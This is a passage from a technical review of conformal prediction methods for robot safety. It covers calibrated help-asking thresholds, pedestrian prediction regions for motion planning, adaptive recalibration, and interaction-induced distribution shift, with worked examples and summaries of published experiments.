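Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a method that guarantees the limits for a fixed calibration set with 90 per cent confidence, and returns no threshold if the data do not support one. It returned none in four to seven of the 14 runs. In the others, the limit on false alarms always held on familiar tasks and held in 40 to 86 per cent of runs on unseen ones. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it counts only the runs that produced a threshold. The method still failed too often on unseen tasks for a user to rely on the old threshold there.

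When Singh and colleagues tested new tasks, their safety limit held in 74 and 71 per cent of splits for two tasks left out of training, but in only 42 per cent for the ketchup task. They conclude that adding a hard and truly novel task requires recalibration.

Recalibration itself takes almost no computing time. Podolinsky and colleagues did it in under two milliseconds, and they had a Gemini model label their 3,180 recorded episodes from video for less than $50. Running a robot through a few hundred new episodes costs far more, and video can't show which bowl a person had in mind.

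### Adjusting the threshold during use

A robot that regularly learns the right answers can adjust its threshold as it works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do this for a robot that learns from demonstrations and from a person's corrections. The person may change their mind about how to do the task. After each correction, the robot updates the threshold:

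q_new = q + (γ/p)(miss − ε).

Here "miss" is 1 if the prediction region did not contain the person's action and 0 if it did, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving a correction at that moment. With ε = 0.10, a miss raises the threshold nine times as much as a success lowers it. Dividing by p gives more weight to corrections the robot was unlikely to receive. Without a correction, the threshold stays the same.

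This method does not require exchangeability, but it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. If scores lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.05, and the robot learns the right answer at every step, the miss rate over T steps is within 21/T of ε. The robot needs 420 answers before the theorem ensures a miss rate within five percentage points of the target, and all the misses could come in the first week. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work over limited periods.

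In a simulated task, a robot carried a cup to a person's preferred place, which changed after several episodes. The person had been giving feedback about 20 per cent of the time. In the first episode after the change, this rose to about 60 per cent with the adaptive threshold and to about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger, the disagreement-based method. The adaptive threshold's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. When only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods did about equally well.

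The team then taught a real arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, and the person later switched to a zigzag. The robot asked for more help after the switch, and its retrained policy followed the zigzag more clearly than the policies from EnsembleDAgger and another baseline. The robot decides whether to ask by comparing the size of the prediction region with a cutoff that the researchers tuned by hand, so the theorem does not determine how often it asks.

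A planner like KnowNo would have trouble using this update, because it learns the right answer only when it asks. When it acts alone, p is zero, so its mistakes never change the threshold. It would need to ask about some of the decisions it would otherwise make alone. If it checked 5 per cent of these decisions, with γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.15, one discovered mistake would raise the threshold by 0.85, almost the whole range of the scores. A smaller γ would avoid such jumps, but the threshold would then adjust more slowly after the user changed.

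## Prediction regions for the motion of pedestrians and vehicles

Any recording of people walking can serve as calibration data for a motion planner. Planning is harder, because a robot among moving people has to find a path around every prediction region, and there may not be one. By contrast, a robot that asks for help can stop and wait for an answer.

### From forecast errors to discs

Lindemann and colleagues build their regions from recordings of whole walks.

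1. They replay each of the N calibration walks. At each time step the forecaster predicts the next H positions, and the software measures how far each prediction falls from the true position. If the scene contains several pedestrians, the score can be the largest error among them.
2. For each number of steps ahead, τ, they sort the N errors and take the one at the conformal rank as the radius q_τ. Each radius gets a failure level of ε/T, where T is the number of steps in the mission.
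3. In use, the robot places a disc of radius q_τ around each forecast position and searches for the cheapest controls that keep it clear of the discs, replanning at every step.

The constraint on the robot's planned position p_τ is

‖p_τ − ŷ_τ‖ ≥ d + q_τ, for τ = 1, …, H,

where ŷ_τ is the forecast position and d is the smallest distance allowed between the centres of the robot and the person. The same idea works for other requirements, such as staying close to someone the robot is following. If the requirement is c ≥ 0, and c changes by at most L for each metre the person moves, the planner demands c ≥ L × q_τ at the forecast position.

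In an invented example, a mission has three half-second steps and ε = 0.15, so each step gets a failure level of 0.05. With 39 calibration walks, the rank is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the radius of each prediction region is the second-largest error at that step. The robot has a radius of 0.3 metres and the person 0.2, and the designer wants a gap of 0.2 metres, so d = 0.7 metres. The robot is to drive 1.5 metres straight ahead. A pedestrian is approaching the same spot at right angles to its path and is forecast to be 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2 metres from that spot after one, two and three steps.

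| Steps ahead | Three largest errors (m) | Radius (m) | Required distance (m) | Distance at constant speed (m) | Distance when slowing (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.74, 0.80, 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Driving at constant speed would be safe if the forecast were exact, but it violates the constraint at the third step. The planned moves are therefore 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1 metres, and the robot executes only the first. After that move, the final moment is two steps away instead of three. If the forecast has not changed and the radii depend only on the number of steps ahead, the required distance for that moment has dropped to 1.15 metres. The robot can then speed up and still reach its destination.

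### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−ε, the robot keeps its distance at every step of the mission. It has four premises:

- The recorded walks and the new ones are exchangeable. Lindemann and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution.
- The one-step discs contain the pedestrians at all T steps with probability at least 1−ε, which splitting the failure level ensures.
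- The planner finds a path that satisfies the constraint at every step.
- People do not react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) drops this premise and recalibrates as the interaction changes how people move.

Only the one-step discs appear in the proof, because the robot executes only the first control before it forecasts again. The 0.80-metre disc in the example could be half as large without affecting the guarantee. The discs for later steps determine how early the robot slows down and whether it will still have a path later. For this reason, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) favours short horizons, as long as the planner can still find a path. If the horizon is too short, the robot can reach a position with no safe path.

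The theorem also assumes that the robot's own motion is exactly predictable and that the pedestrians' current positions are known, though neither is quite true for a real robot.

### Tests in simulated crowds

In their first test, Lindemann and colleagues simulated three pedestrians over 20 steps of an eighth of a second. They used 2,000 walks for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with a target coverage of 95 per cent. The discs computed at the start contained the pedestrians at all 20 steps in 498 of the 500 test cases. This coverage of 99.6 per cent is well above the target, which suggests that the discs were larger than necessary. Replanning at every step, instead of following the initial plan to the end, lowered the average cost of the robot's path from 414 to 367.

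In the second test, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The car planned twice a second and looked five seconds ahead. It came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, and the target was at most five.

This is encouraging, but the team departed from the theorem in three ways. They judged that they had too few recordings for 60 steps, so they set the radii as if the mission had 30. The union bound therefore guarantees only 90 per cent coverage over 60 steps. For each look-ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the mission. They also let the planner break the constraint at a penalty, because its model of the car did not match the simulator's.

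### Smaller regions from the same data

The simplest way to shrink the discs is to stop splitting the failure level. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each walk a single score, its worst weighted error over the horizon:

S = max(α₁e₁, …, α_T e_T).

The disc at step τ then has radius q/α_τ. The weights matter because errors grow as the predictions reach further ahead. Suppose the errors one, two and three steps ahead are in the ratio 1:2:4. With equal weights, the third step would almost always determine the score, and all three discs would be as large as the third step requires. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a threshold of q = 0.8 gives radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 metres.

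Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights that make q smallest on 50 walks, then calibrate on 596 others. With a target of 95 per cent, coverage of the whole horizon averaged 95.6 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent when the 5 per cent error allowance was split equally over the 20 steps. The discs were also considerably smaller. The gain was smaller for forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to the pedestrian data having more extreme errors. Splitting the allowance requires the 99.75th percentile of the errors at each step, which is large when a few forecasts are very wrong.

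Their score covers forecasts made at one moment, but a robot that replans makes new forecasts at every step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) uses the worst error over all forecasts made during the mission, after dividing each error by the largest error of its kind in the training data. With a 90 per cent target, the resulting regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for splitting. They were tighter than the regions from splitting, but still larger than the target required.

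Changing a prediction region's shape can shrink it more than improving the weighting. If a forecaster is often wrong about people's walking speed but rarely about their direction, its errors might reach 1 metre along the path and 0.25 metres across it. A disc containing those errors covers 3.14 square metres, while an ellipse covers 0.79. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, estimate the ellipse's orientation and proportions from each pedestrian's past forecast errors and calibrate its size separately. In simulated crowds, the average area fell by 60 per cent, from 0.885 to 0.352 square metres, and coverage rose by three to six percentage points.

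A single ellipse still fits poorly when the future has distinct outcomes. A car at a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight, but it will not end up in the space between those routes. Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates*, sort the forecast errors into clusters and fit one convex shape around each. The score of a position is its smallest scaled distance to any of the shapes, because the car needs to be in only one of them. Calibration on separate data then enlarges or shrinks all the shapes together. The researchers simulated a car that took each of the three routes with equal probability and compared the regions for its position five seconds ahead, at 90 per cent coverage.

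| Shape fitted to each cluster | Reduction in area compared with one disc |
|---|---|
| Convex polygon | 68.9% |
| Ellipse | 66.9% |
| Rectangle | 59.4% |

Using several shapes mattered much more than their exact form. The forecaster in this test assumed that the car would keep its speed and rate of turn, so it could not predict the three routes. A forecaster that already predicts each route separately would probably benefit less from using several shapes. Convex shapes also suit planners. Other methods can fit the errors more closely, but their regions are often too irregular for a planner to use in real time.

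### When no path is left

Suppose the robot from the earlier example meets someone walking down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. The robot's centre can be at most 1.2 metres from the middle, but to pass, it must be at least 0.7 metres plus the disc's radius from the middle, so the radius can be at most 0.5 metres. The discs one and two steps ahead leave enough room, but the disc three steps ahead fills the corridor. The robot can plan to wait or back away, but if the person keeps coming and a wall or another person is behind the robot, no plan satisfies the constraint.

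In the milder version, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the robot stands still because everything ahead looks unsafe. If the planner finds no path, the safety theorem no longer applies, because it assumes a path at every step. A stricter target makes misses rarer, but it also enlarges the discs, so there are more moments when the robot has no guarantee. In the CARLA test, the planner found no path when Lindemann and colleagues had it plan the whole mission at the start.

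A path that exists at the start can also disappear later, because a new forecast may shift towards the robot's destination and rule out the earlier plan. Stamouli and colleagues prevent this by keeping the old regions. With probability at least 1−ε, every region issued for a given future moment contains the pedestrian, so a position is safe if it is far enough from at least one of them. The planner therefore only has to satisfy the least restrictive constraint issued so far for each moment. The rest of the previous plan always remains acceptable, so a path is guaranteed at every later step if one existed at the start.

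In a simulation with three pedestrians, the planner of Lindemann and colleagues classified the destination as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, which left it with no path. The planner with the relaxed constraint reached the destination. This was a single trajectory, although the proof covers the general case. The condition at the start is hard to meet because the first plan has to avoid prediction regions through the end of the mission, when forecasts are worst. Meeting it may be realistic for a 20-step mission, but probably not for a long drive through traffic.

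### Adjusting the level after each miss

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, calibrate during the mission itself. They need no recorded walks and no exchangeability, and the robot may influence how people move. At each step, the robot compares the pedestrian's position with its earlier forecasts and updates the failure level it uses to compute the radius:

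ε_new = ε_old + γ(ε − miss).

As in the threshold update for robots that learn from corrections, "miss" is 1 or 0 and γ is a step size. The radius is the conformal quantile of the errors seen so far, taken at the current level. A miss lowers the level, which enlarges the next disc, while each success raises the level slightly. The robot learns the three-step error only three steps after the forecast, so the radius for three-step forecasts is always based on forecasts made at least three steps earlier.

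The guarantee concerns the average over the mission. If a path exists at every step, the average probability of keeping the required distance over T steps is at least

1 − ε − (ε₀ + γ)/(Tγ),

where ε₀ is the level at the start. With ε and ε₀ at 0.10 and γ at 0.05, the last term is 3/T, so the average over 100 steps is at least 87 per cent. The proof needs an infinite disc whenever the level falls to zero. In practice, Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the largest error that the obstacle's limited acceleration allows.

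The misses may cluster here too. Suppose a pedestrian walks steadily for 24 time steps, turns and crosses in front of the robot for three, and then walks away. The disc contains the pedestrian at every time step except the three during the crossing.

| Steps | What the pedestrian does | Misses | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | Walks steadily, at a distance | 0 | 0.22 |
| 25–27 | Crosses in front of the robot | 3 | 0.085 |
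| 28–30 | Walks away | 0 | 0.10 |

Coverage is 27 out of 30, exactly the 90 per cent target, but all three misses come when the pedestrian is closest. The calm stretch made this worse because the level had risen to 0.22 by step 25, so the radius was only the 20th smallest of the 24 earlier errors. At steps 26 and 27 it was the 22nd smallest of 25 and the 24th smallest of 26, both still errors from the calm stretch. The disc grew to the size of the crossing errors only at step 28, after the danger had passed.

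Li and colleagues measured a similar dip in simulated crowds, where streams of people crossed the robot's route in a way it had not been trained on. With adaptive discs and a 90 per cent target, coverage of the one-step forecasts was 88 per cent at step 10, 52 per cent at step 40 and 91 per cent at step 80. An average run lasted about 70 steps, so the dip came in the middle. Ellipses made the dip smaller, with coverage of 74 per cent at step 40. The team also capped the regions at a radius of 1 metre, which by itself voids the long-run guarantee.

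A larger γ makes the discs react faster, but sudden jumps in their size can leave the robot without a path. Dixit and colleagues found this when they simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each target. At ε = 0.05, the drone avoided the frisbee whenever its planner found a path, and on average it passed 36 to 45 per cent closer to the frisbee than with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. But the planner found a path in only 81 per cent of throws, compared with 90 and 98 per cent for the other two. Dixit and colleagues suggest using a backup controller when the planner finds no path.

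### Fallback controllers for unfamiliar motion

In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) train several forecasters on the same data and use the disagreement between the forecasters' predictions to decide when a backup controller should take over. Disagreement tends to rise when a pedestrian behaves unlike anyone in the training data. If it exceeds a conformal threshold, the car ignores the forecasts and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. At 2 metres per second, that region has a radius of 6 metres after three seconds.

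They tested each method in 20 simulations of the car at a crossing. In the normal case, pedestrians followed recorded paths. In the other, which they call "insurance fraud", the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car.

| Method | Normal case: car got past the pedestrian | Pedestrian runs at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 70% | collisions |
| Discs of Lindemann and colleagues | 60% | collisions |
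| Switching controller | 60% | no collisions |
| Reachable region only | never | no collisions |

The discs failed in the second case because their calibration data contained nobody who behaved this way. The switching controller was as efficient as the discs in the normal case and as safe as the reachable region in the second. However, the conformal threshold guarantees only a limit on false alarms, since it is calibrated on familiar behaviour. How often the detector detects unfamiliar behaviour has to be measured, and here the rate was 91.3 per cent, with 4.4 per cent false alarms.

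Contreras and colleagues also applied the detector to Trajectron++, a large forecasting model, on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city traffic. The detector flagged 91.7 per cent of 230 trajectories with altered pedestrian behaviour, but also 13.9 per cent of 6,230 normal ones. They had calibrated it for about 4 per cent false alarms per data point, but counted a trajectory as abnormal if any of its steps raised an alarm. Braking for every false alarm would slow a car considerably in a city, and they acknowledge that the fallback may be too cautious in dense traffic.

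Another approach, used in *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), is to penalise plans that enter a region rather than treat the regions as hard constraints. The planner therefore always returns a plan, and the software then checks the whole plan against the regions. If the plan fails, the robot tries a short list of manoeuvres, such as holding still, slowing down or turning while braking, and picks one that passes. If none passes, it brakes and records that it acted without certification.

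Their guarantee includes these failures openly. The share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone is at most

ε + r_T + (share of steps with an untracked pedestrian or no certified manoeuvre).

The bound is useful only if uncertified steps are rare and the mission is long. The allowance r_T shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/log T. With the tuning constant in its formula set to 1, r_T is 0.23 after 1,000 steps and still 0.17 after 10,000.

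### Results in dense crowds

Guo and colleagues compared their method, *CoCoNav*, with the adaptive planner of Dixit and colleagues in simulated areas of 10 by 10 metres. With eight people walking towards the robot, the adaptive planner's prediction regions were so large that it made long detours and never reached the goal within the time limit. Its runs averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 for *CoCoNav*. With eight or twelve pedestrians, *CoCoNav* reached the goal in at least 80 per cent of runs and collided in at most 10 per cent, in every type of crowd. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

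A separate comparison, with eight people walking in all directions, isolated the effect of the regions. The adaptive regions repeatedly grew without limit, and the planner that used them as hard constraints reached the goal in 20 per cent of runs. With *CoCoNav*'s bounded regions, the robot reached the goal in every run, but 20 per cent of the runs included a collision. These runs still counted as successes because the success rate was based only on arrival. Checking the plan before execution increased the average closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 metres, a small gain given that the distance varied by 0.04 to 0.08 metres between runs.

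Li and colleagues ran a larger test, with 20 people in an area of 12 by 12 metres and 1,250 runs per setting. They trained a navigation policy with a penalty for entering the regions, but no constraint kept the robot out of them during use. In familiar crowds, the policy trained with elliptical regions collided with someone in 2.2 per cent of runs. Collisions were far more common when people moved in ways not included in training.

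| Unfamiliar motion | Runs with a collision, discs | Runs with a collision, ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| Streams crossing the robot's route | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Streams merging into its route | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| People speeding up during the run | 25.1% | 24.3% |

Ellipses helped most when people crossed the route, and made little difference when only their speed changed. Better regions may not prevent every collision in the crossing streams, because the people there walked at about 1.8 metres per second and the robot's top speed was 1 metre per second.

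## When the robot's plan changes how others move

The safety theorem of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that people ignore the robot. But people speed up, wait or step aside when a robot approaches, so the safety margin affects the forecast errors it is calculated from. The margin shapes the robot's plan, the plan changes how people move, and their movements change the forecast errors. *Who Moved My Distribution?* calls this endogenous distribution shift because the robot's own controller causes it. Unlike an external shift, such as a change of season or user, it can recur after every recalibration.

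### A margin that undermines itself

In the earlier example of a corridor 3 metres wide, the robot must stay 0.7 metres from people, measured centre to centre, and can get at most 1.2 metres from the middle. An engineer first records people walking down the middle while the robot creeps along the wall. The people keep walking straight, and calibration at a 90 per cent target gives a radius of 0.3 metres. The robot may now pass 1.0 metre from a person's forecast position, so the planner sends it past at that distance and at full speed.

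Some people sidestep when they see the faster robot coming, and a few choose the same side as the robot. If someone steps 0.6 metres towards it, the distance between them drops to 0.4 metres, less than their combined radii of 0.5 metres, so they collide. The old radius, which was right for a slow robot, is too small for a fast one.

| Round | What the robot does | How people respond | Radius from this round's data | Distance the next plan must keep |
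|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creeps along the wall | Walk straight | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 | Passes at full speed | Some sidestep | 0.6 m | 1.3 m |
| 3 | Stops in the middle | Walk around it | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |

After the second round, the required distance exceeds the 1.2 metres available, so the robot stops. People then curve around it. A forecaster that predicts straight paths gets this wrong, so recalibration produces an even larger radius. The margin and the plan are now consistent, but the robot never moves. Creeping along the wall needed a radius of only 0.3 metres, but the planner can't return to that plan because the new margin rules out passing at any speed.

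### Simulating the crowd's response

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, run this loop in simulation before the robot moves.

1. A trained network forecasts everyone's next five positions from the recent motion of the people and the robot.
2. The planner treats these forecasts as exact and computes a first plan.
3. A simulator runs the scene several times with the robot following that plan. The simulated people react to the robot and to one another, and their goals vary.
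4. The software measures the forecast errors in these runs and computes a conformal radius for each number of steps ahead.
5. The planner computes a new plan with these radii. A penalty for departing from the previous plan discourages large jumps.
6. The software repeats steps 3 to 5 until the plan and radii stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. The robot then executes part of the final plan, and the whole procedure starts again.

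The simulator uses ORCA, a standard algorithm in which each agent chooses a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming the others do the same.

In the main test, a simulated robot crossed a crowd of ten people in 100 cases. Huang and colleagues compared their radii with fixed radii calibrated on crowds without a robot, and with a version of Dixit and colleagues' adaptive radii.

| Radii | Steps executed before replanning | Coverage | Arrived without a collision | Time to goal |
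|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | 85% | 99% | 11.35 s |
| Adaptive | 5 | 91% | 98% | 11.66 s |
| Interaction-aware | 5 | 93% | 98% | 11.12 s |
| Fixed | 1 | 82% | 100% | 11.25 s |
| Adaptive | 1 | 96% | 96% | 12.95 s |
| Interaction-aware | 1 | 90% | 97% | 11.33 s |

Interaction-aware calibration raised coverage over the fixed radii and added almost no time, but it did not reduce collisions. The differences of one to three runs in 100 are too small to rank the methods on safety. Coverage for all the radii also exceeded the guaranteed 75 per cent, which comes from a failure level of 0.05 at each of the five steps. The simulated people evidently reacted too mildly to make ordinary calibration fail, so the test provides little evidence about the cases the method was designed for.

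The accompanying theorem states that if the loop has converged and the planner has found a path, the robot stays clear of all N people for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − εNT. With ε = 0.05, ten people and five steps, this lower bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 90 per cent guarantee with the same numbers of people and steps would need ε = 0.002. The proof also treats errors from overlapping stretches of the same simulated walks as exchangeable. They generally are not, for the same reason that pooled steps of a task are not.

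### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

Huang and colleagues used ORCA both inside their method and to move the people in the tests, so the simulator's model of human behaviour was correct. One round of simulation gave the same coverage as ten, which they attribute to this match. They expect real crowds to require more rounds.

More rounds might not help, however, because they fit the plan to the simulator even if the simulator is wrong about people. ORCA's agents always do their share of the avoiding, which a person reading a phone does not do. If every simulated pedestrian makes way for a fast robot, the planner may settle on a plan that works only when people make way. A designer could check for this by comparing forecast errors in the simulator with errors recorded near the real robot. This takes some real interaction data, though probably less than calibrating on such data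 alone.

### Whether the loop settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* uses a similar loop but calibrates on paths collected while the current controller is running. It also gives a condition for convergence. Suppose that the radius changes by at most a for each unit of change in the distribution of people's paths, and that this distribution changes by at most b for each metre of change in the radius. If

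a × b < 1,

the loop converges to a single stable combination of radius and behaviour. With a × b = 0.5, a radius that is 0.4 metres too large is at most 0.2 metres off after one round and 0.1 after two.

According to the paper, a is at most 1 under mild assumptions, so convergence depends mainly on b. A bound on b requires the plan to change smoothly with the radius. No such bound exists in the corridor, because the robot passes if the radius is 0.50 metres and stops if it is 0.51. Suppose the robot now stops beside the wall instead of in the middle. People walk straight past it, and the radius falls back to 0.3 metres. The robot then passes at full speed, the radius rises to 0.6 metres, and the robot stops again, so the loop alternates between the two radii forever. A radius of 0.3 metres is unsafe when the robot passes at full speed, and 0.6 metres is more than it needs when it stops.

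Even when the loop converges, the guarantee applies only to the final controller, and the robot may be unsafe in earlier rounds. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. The other agents used the same kind of planner as the robot, but without the safety margin.

### Widening the margin to allow for each update

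Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, criticise guarantees that hold only after convergence and try to make every update safe. The robot runs its current plan many times, and calibration on these runs gives a radius q that is valid for that plan. The new plan gets a larger radius:

r_new = q + β × (largest change in any control input).

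Here β limits how far a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's controls. The change in the plan itself depends on the new radius, so the formula seems circular. To resolve this, suppose that changing the radius by 1 metre changes the controls by at most L, and let κ = βL. If q is no larger than the old radius, the smallest radius that meets the requirement is

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ).

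Suppose the robot starts with a cautious radius of 2 metres, the runs give q = 0.8, and κ = 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. Reducing the radius by 0.96 metres can shift people's paths by at most 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres, and the new radius covers this shift because 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. A radius of 0.8 metres would not account for people's reaction to the change.

For each update, the new plan is safe throughout a new run with probability at least 1−ε, with confidence 1−δ over the draw of calibration runs. This guarantee requires a safe starting radius, a feasible plan and a valid β. Safety does not depend on convergence, which the theory guarantees only when κ is below 1/3.

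A valid β is the hardest of these to obtain. The value given by its formula grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from data. No useful β exists when a tiny change in the plan can abruptly change what a person does. For example, a pedestrian might cross in front of a car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour but wait for one travelling at 21, a difference of several metres in the pedestrian's position.

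The method also needs many repeated runs. The main experiment used 1,000 between updates, and each plan was a fixed sequence of controls that did not respond to the pedestrian during the run. The method therefore suits a shuttle that passes the same crossing all day better than a robot in an unfamiliar corridor. The confidence applies to each update separately. With δ = 0.05, the union bound gives no positive lower bound on the probability that 20 updates are all safe.

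In that experiment, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the researchers deliberately used a forecaster that ignored this reaction. With a 90 per cent coverage target, the widened radii shrank to about 0.78 metres and kept their coverage. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had stabilised. Two rules that calibrated just once ended with radii of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero. A loss of coverage does not necessarily mean a collision, because a pedestrian who leaves the region by moving away from the car is in no danger from it.

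A second simulation placed one drone among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five updates, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. There were no collisions under any of the rules, including those without the allowance. The researchers explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions with one another, so a change in the first drone's plan hardly affected them. The researchers' convergence theorem did not apply because they set κ to 0.6, but the radius still settled.

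*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the idea from fixed plans to feedback controllers, assuming a bound on how much changing the policy can raise the nonconformity score. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to decide how far an untested policy may depart from it. Their experiments include question answering and biomolecular engineering.

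### Asking people where they are going

A robot can also ask people what they intend to do. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) assume that a person has one of a short list of intents, such as driving through one of five narrow hallways. Their system, RCIP, gives each intent a probability, keeps the intents whose probability is above a threshold and plans an action for each. If the remaining intents all call for the same action, the robot takes it. Otherwise, the robot asks the person what they intend. For example, if the person might take hallway 4 or 5 and the robot should take hallway 1 in both cases, it takes hallway 1 without asking.

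KnowNo calibrates only a threshold, while RCIP also calibrates the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the predicted probabilities. RCIP tests 10,000 combinations of threshold and temperature on 400 recorded interactions. A statistical test keeps the combinations for which the prediction set misses the right action in at most a fraction ε of cases and the help rate stays below a limit the user chooses. If no combination passes, the user has to relax one of the limits. The result holds for a fixed calibration set with 99 per cent confidence, and it covers the whole episode in tasks with several steps.

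As in KnowNo, the robot takes the right action at every step of the calibration episodes. Until the first miss, the threshold therefore affects when the robot asks for help but not how it moves. This removes the circularity as long as the questions don't change people's behaviour. After a miss, the robot may ask more often than expected from calibration, so the limit on how often it asks becomes the calibrated limit plus ε. With ε = 0.15, a user who wants the robot to ask for help in at most 30 per cent of episodes has to calibrate for a limit of 15 per cent.

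In the simulated hallway task, with a target of 85 per cent, RCIP chose the right plan in 86 per cent of episodes and asked for help in 27 per cent. KnowNo reached 87 per cent but asked for help in 58 per cent. A robot that never asked succeeded in 59 per cent. With better intent predictors, RCIP's help rate fell to 4 per cent and then to zero. The difference in help rates was smaller when real robot arms sorted household objects, with RCIP asking in 87 per cent of episodes and KnowNo in 98 per cent.

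Results from a second simulation, in which a robot accompanied a person around a house, are harder to interpret. RCIP succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes with a reported help rate of zero, while the robot that never asked for help succeeded in only 61 per cent. Both robots apparently acted on a single option every time, so it is unclear why their success rates differed so much. The temperature setting might explain some of the difference.

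Lidard and colleagues assume that people cooperate, that their intents come from a finite list, and that they can state their intents when asked. These assumptions are realistic for two vehicles that meet at a set of hallways, but a robot in a station concourse can't ask twenty strangers which way they will walk.

### Adjusting caution from what happens

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without prediction regions. They give the planner a caution weight w, which determines how strongly it avoids forecast positions, and update it after each step:

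w_new = w + η(loss − ε).

The loss measures how badly the last decision turned out, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here ε is the average loss the user allows, and η is a step size. After T steps, the average loss is at most

ε + ((w_safe − w_start)/η + K)/T.

The bound holds however people respond, even if they try to get in the robot's way, but it assumes there is a safe level of caution, w_safe, that keeps the average loss within ε over any K steps. Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the robot is too close to someone, ε = 0.05, η = 0.1, K = 10, and the weight starts one unit below the safe level. The extra term in the bound is then 20/T, so after 400 steps the robot has been too close at most 10 per cent of the time. The assumption that a safe level exists may fail if people walk into the robot even when it stands still. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) makes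 the same assumption for groups of robots that plan separately.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a video of pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset, with one start and one goal for the robot. The loss was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres.

| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
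|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
| Adaptive prediction regions, fastest run | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | yes |
| Adjusted caution, smallest η | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Adjusted caution, largest η | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | no |
| Always cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |

With a large enough step size, the robot hit nobody and arrived sooner than it did with prediction regions. A wrong forecast for a distant pedestrian enlarged the regions, which could block the robot, but it did not affect the loss. Average distance was a poor measure of safety, because even the planner that ignored people met the 2-metre target, and it collided with someone.

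The pedestrians' movements were also recorded in advance, so they could not react to the robot. Some of the collisions with prediction regions happened because the robot stood still and a recorded pedestrian walked into it, which a real person would probably have avoided. The theorem allows for people's reactions, but this experiment did not include any.

*CoCoNav*, the crowd planner that checks each plan before executing it, also adjusts itself during the run. Guo and colleagues update its radii from forecast errors rather than from the consequences of decisions, so their method belongs with the adaptive prediction regions. It combines the errors for all tracked pedestrians into one score and applies the resulting radius to each of them, so one badly forecast person on the far side of the crowd can widen the margin around everyone.

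Guo and colleagues' system bounds how often the robot comes too close over the long run without needing a model of how people respond, but it adapts its radii only after people have reacted. Each radius depends partly on the latest misses and partly on the accumulated excess of misses over the target. In simulations with eight people, removing the accumulated part changed neither the success rate nor the collision rate, and lengthened the average run only from 28.8 to 29.5 seconds. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but give no collision or success rates for those trials.

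## Error bounds on learned dynamics and perception in safety filters

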